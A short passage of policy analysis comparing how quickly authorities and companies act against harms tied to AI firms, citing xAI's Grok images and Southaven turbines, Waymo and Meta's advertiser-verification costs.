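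Authorities that can stop a harm seem more likely to act quickly when they do not share in the gains from it. xAI produced both Grok's images and the turbine exhaust in Southaven. X restricted the images within 16 days, but Mississippi let xAI's temporary turbines run for more than a year. The state stood to gain about $20 billion of investment from xAI, while Malaysia and Indonesia had little to lose by blocking Grok.

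How much the company stands to lose may matter as much. X lost one feature of one chatbot, Waymo kept its city rides, and cryptography research is a small part of what AI companies do. Meta's staff, by contrast, thought that verifying every advertiser could cost up to $9.9 billion in the first year. The first three cases are therefore good evidence that companies will quickly give up a small gain under pressure, but weak evidence that they would give up a large one.
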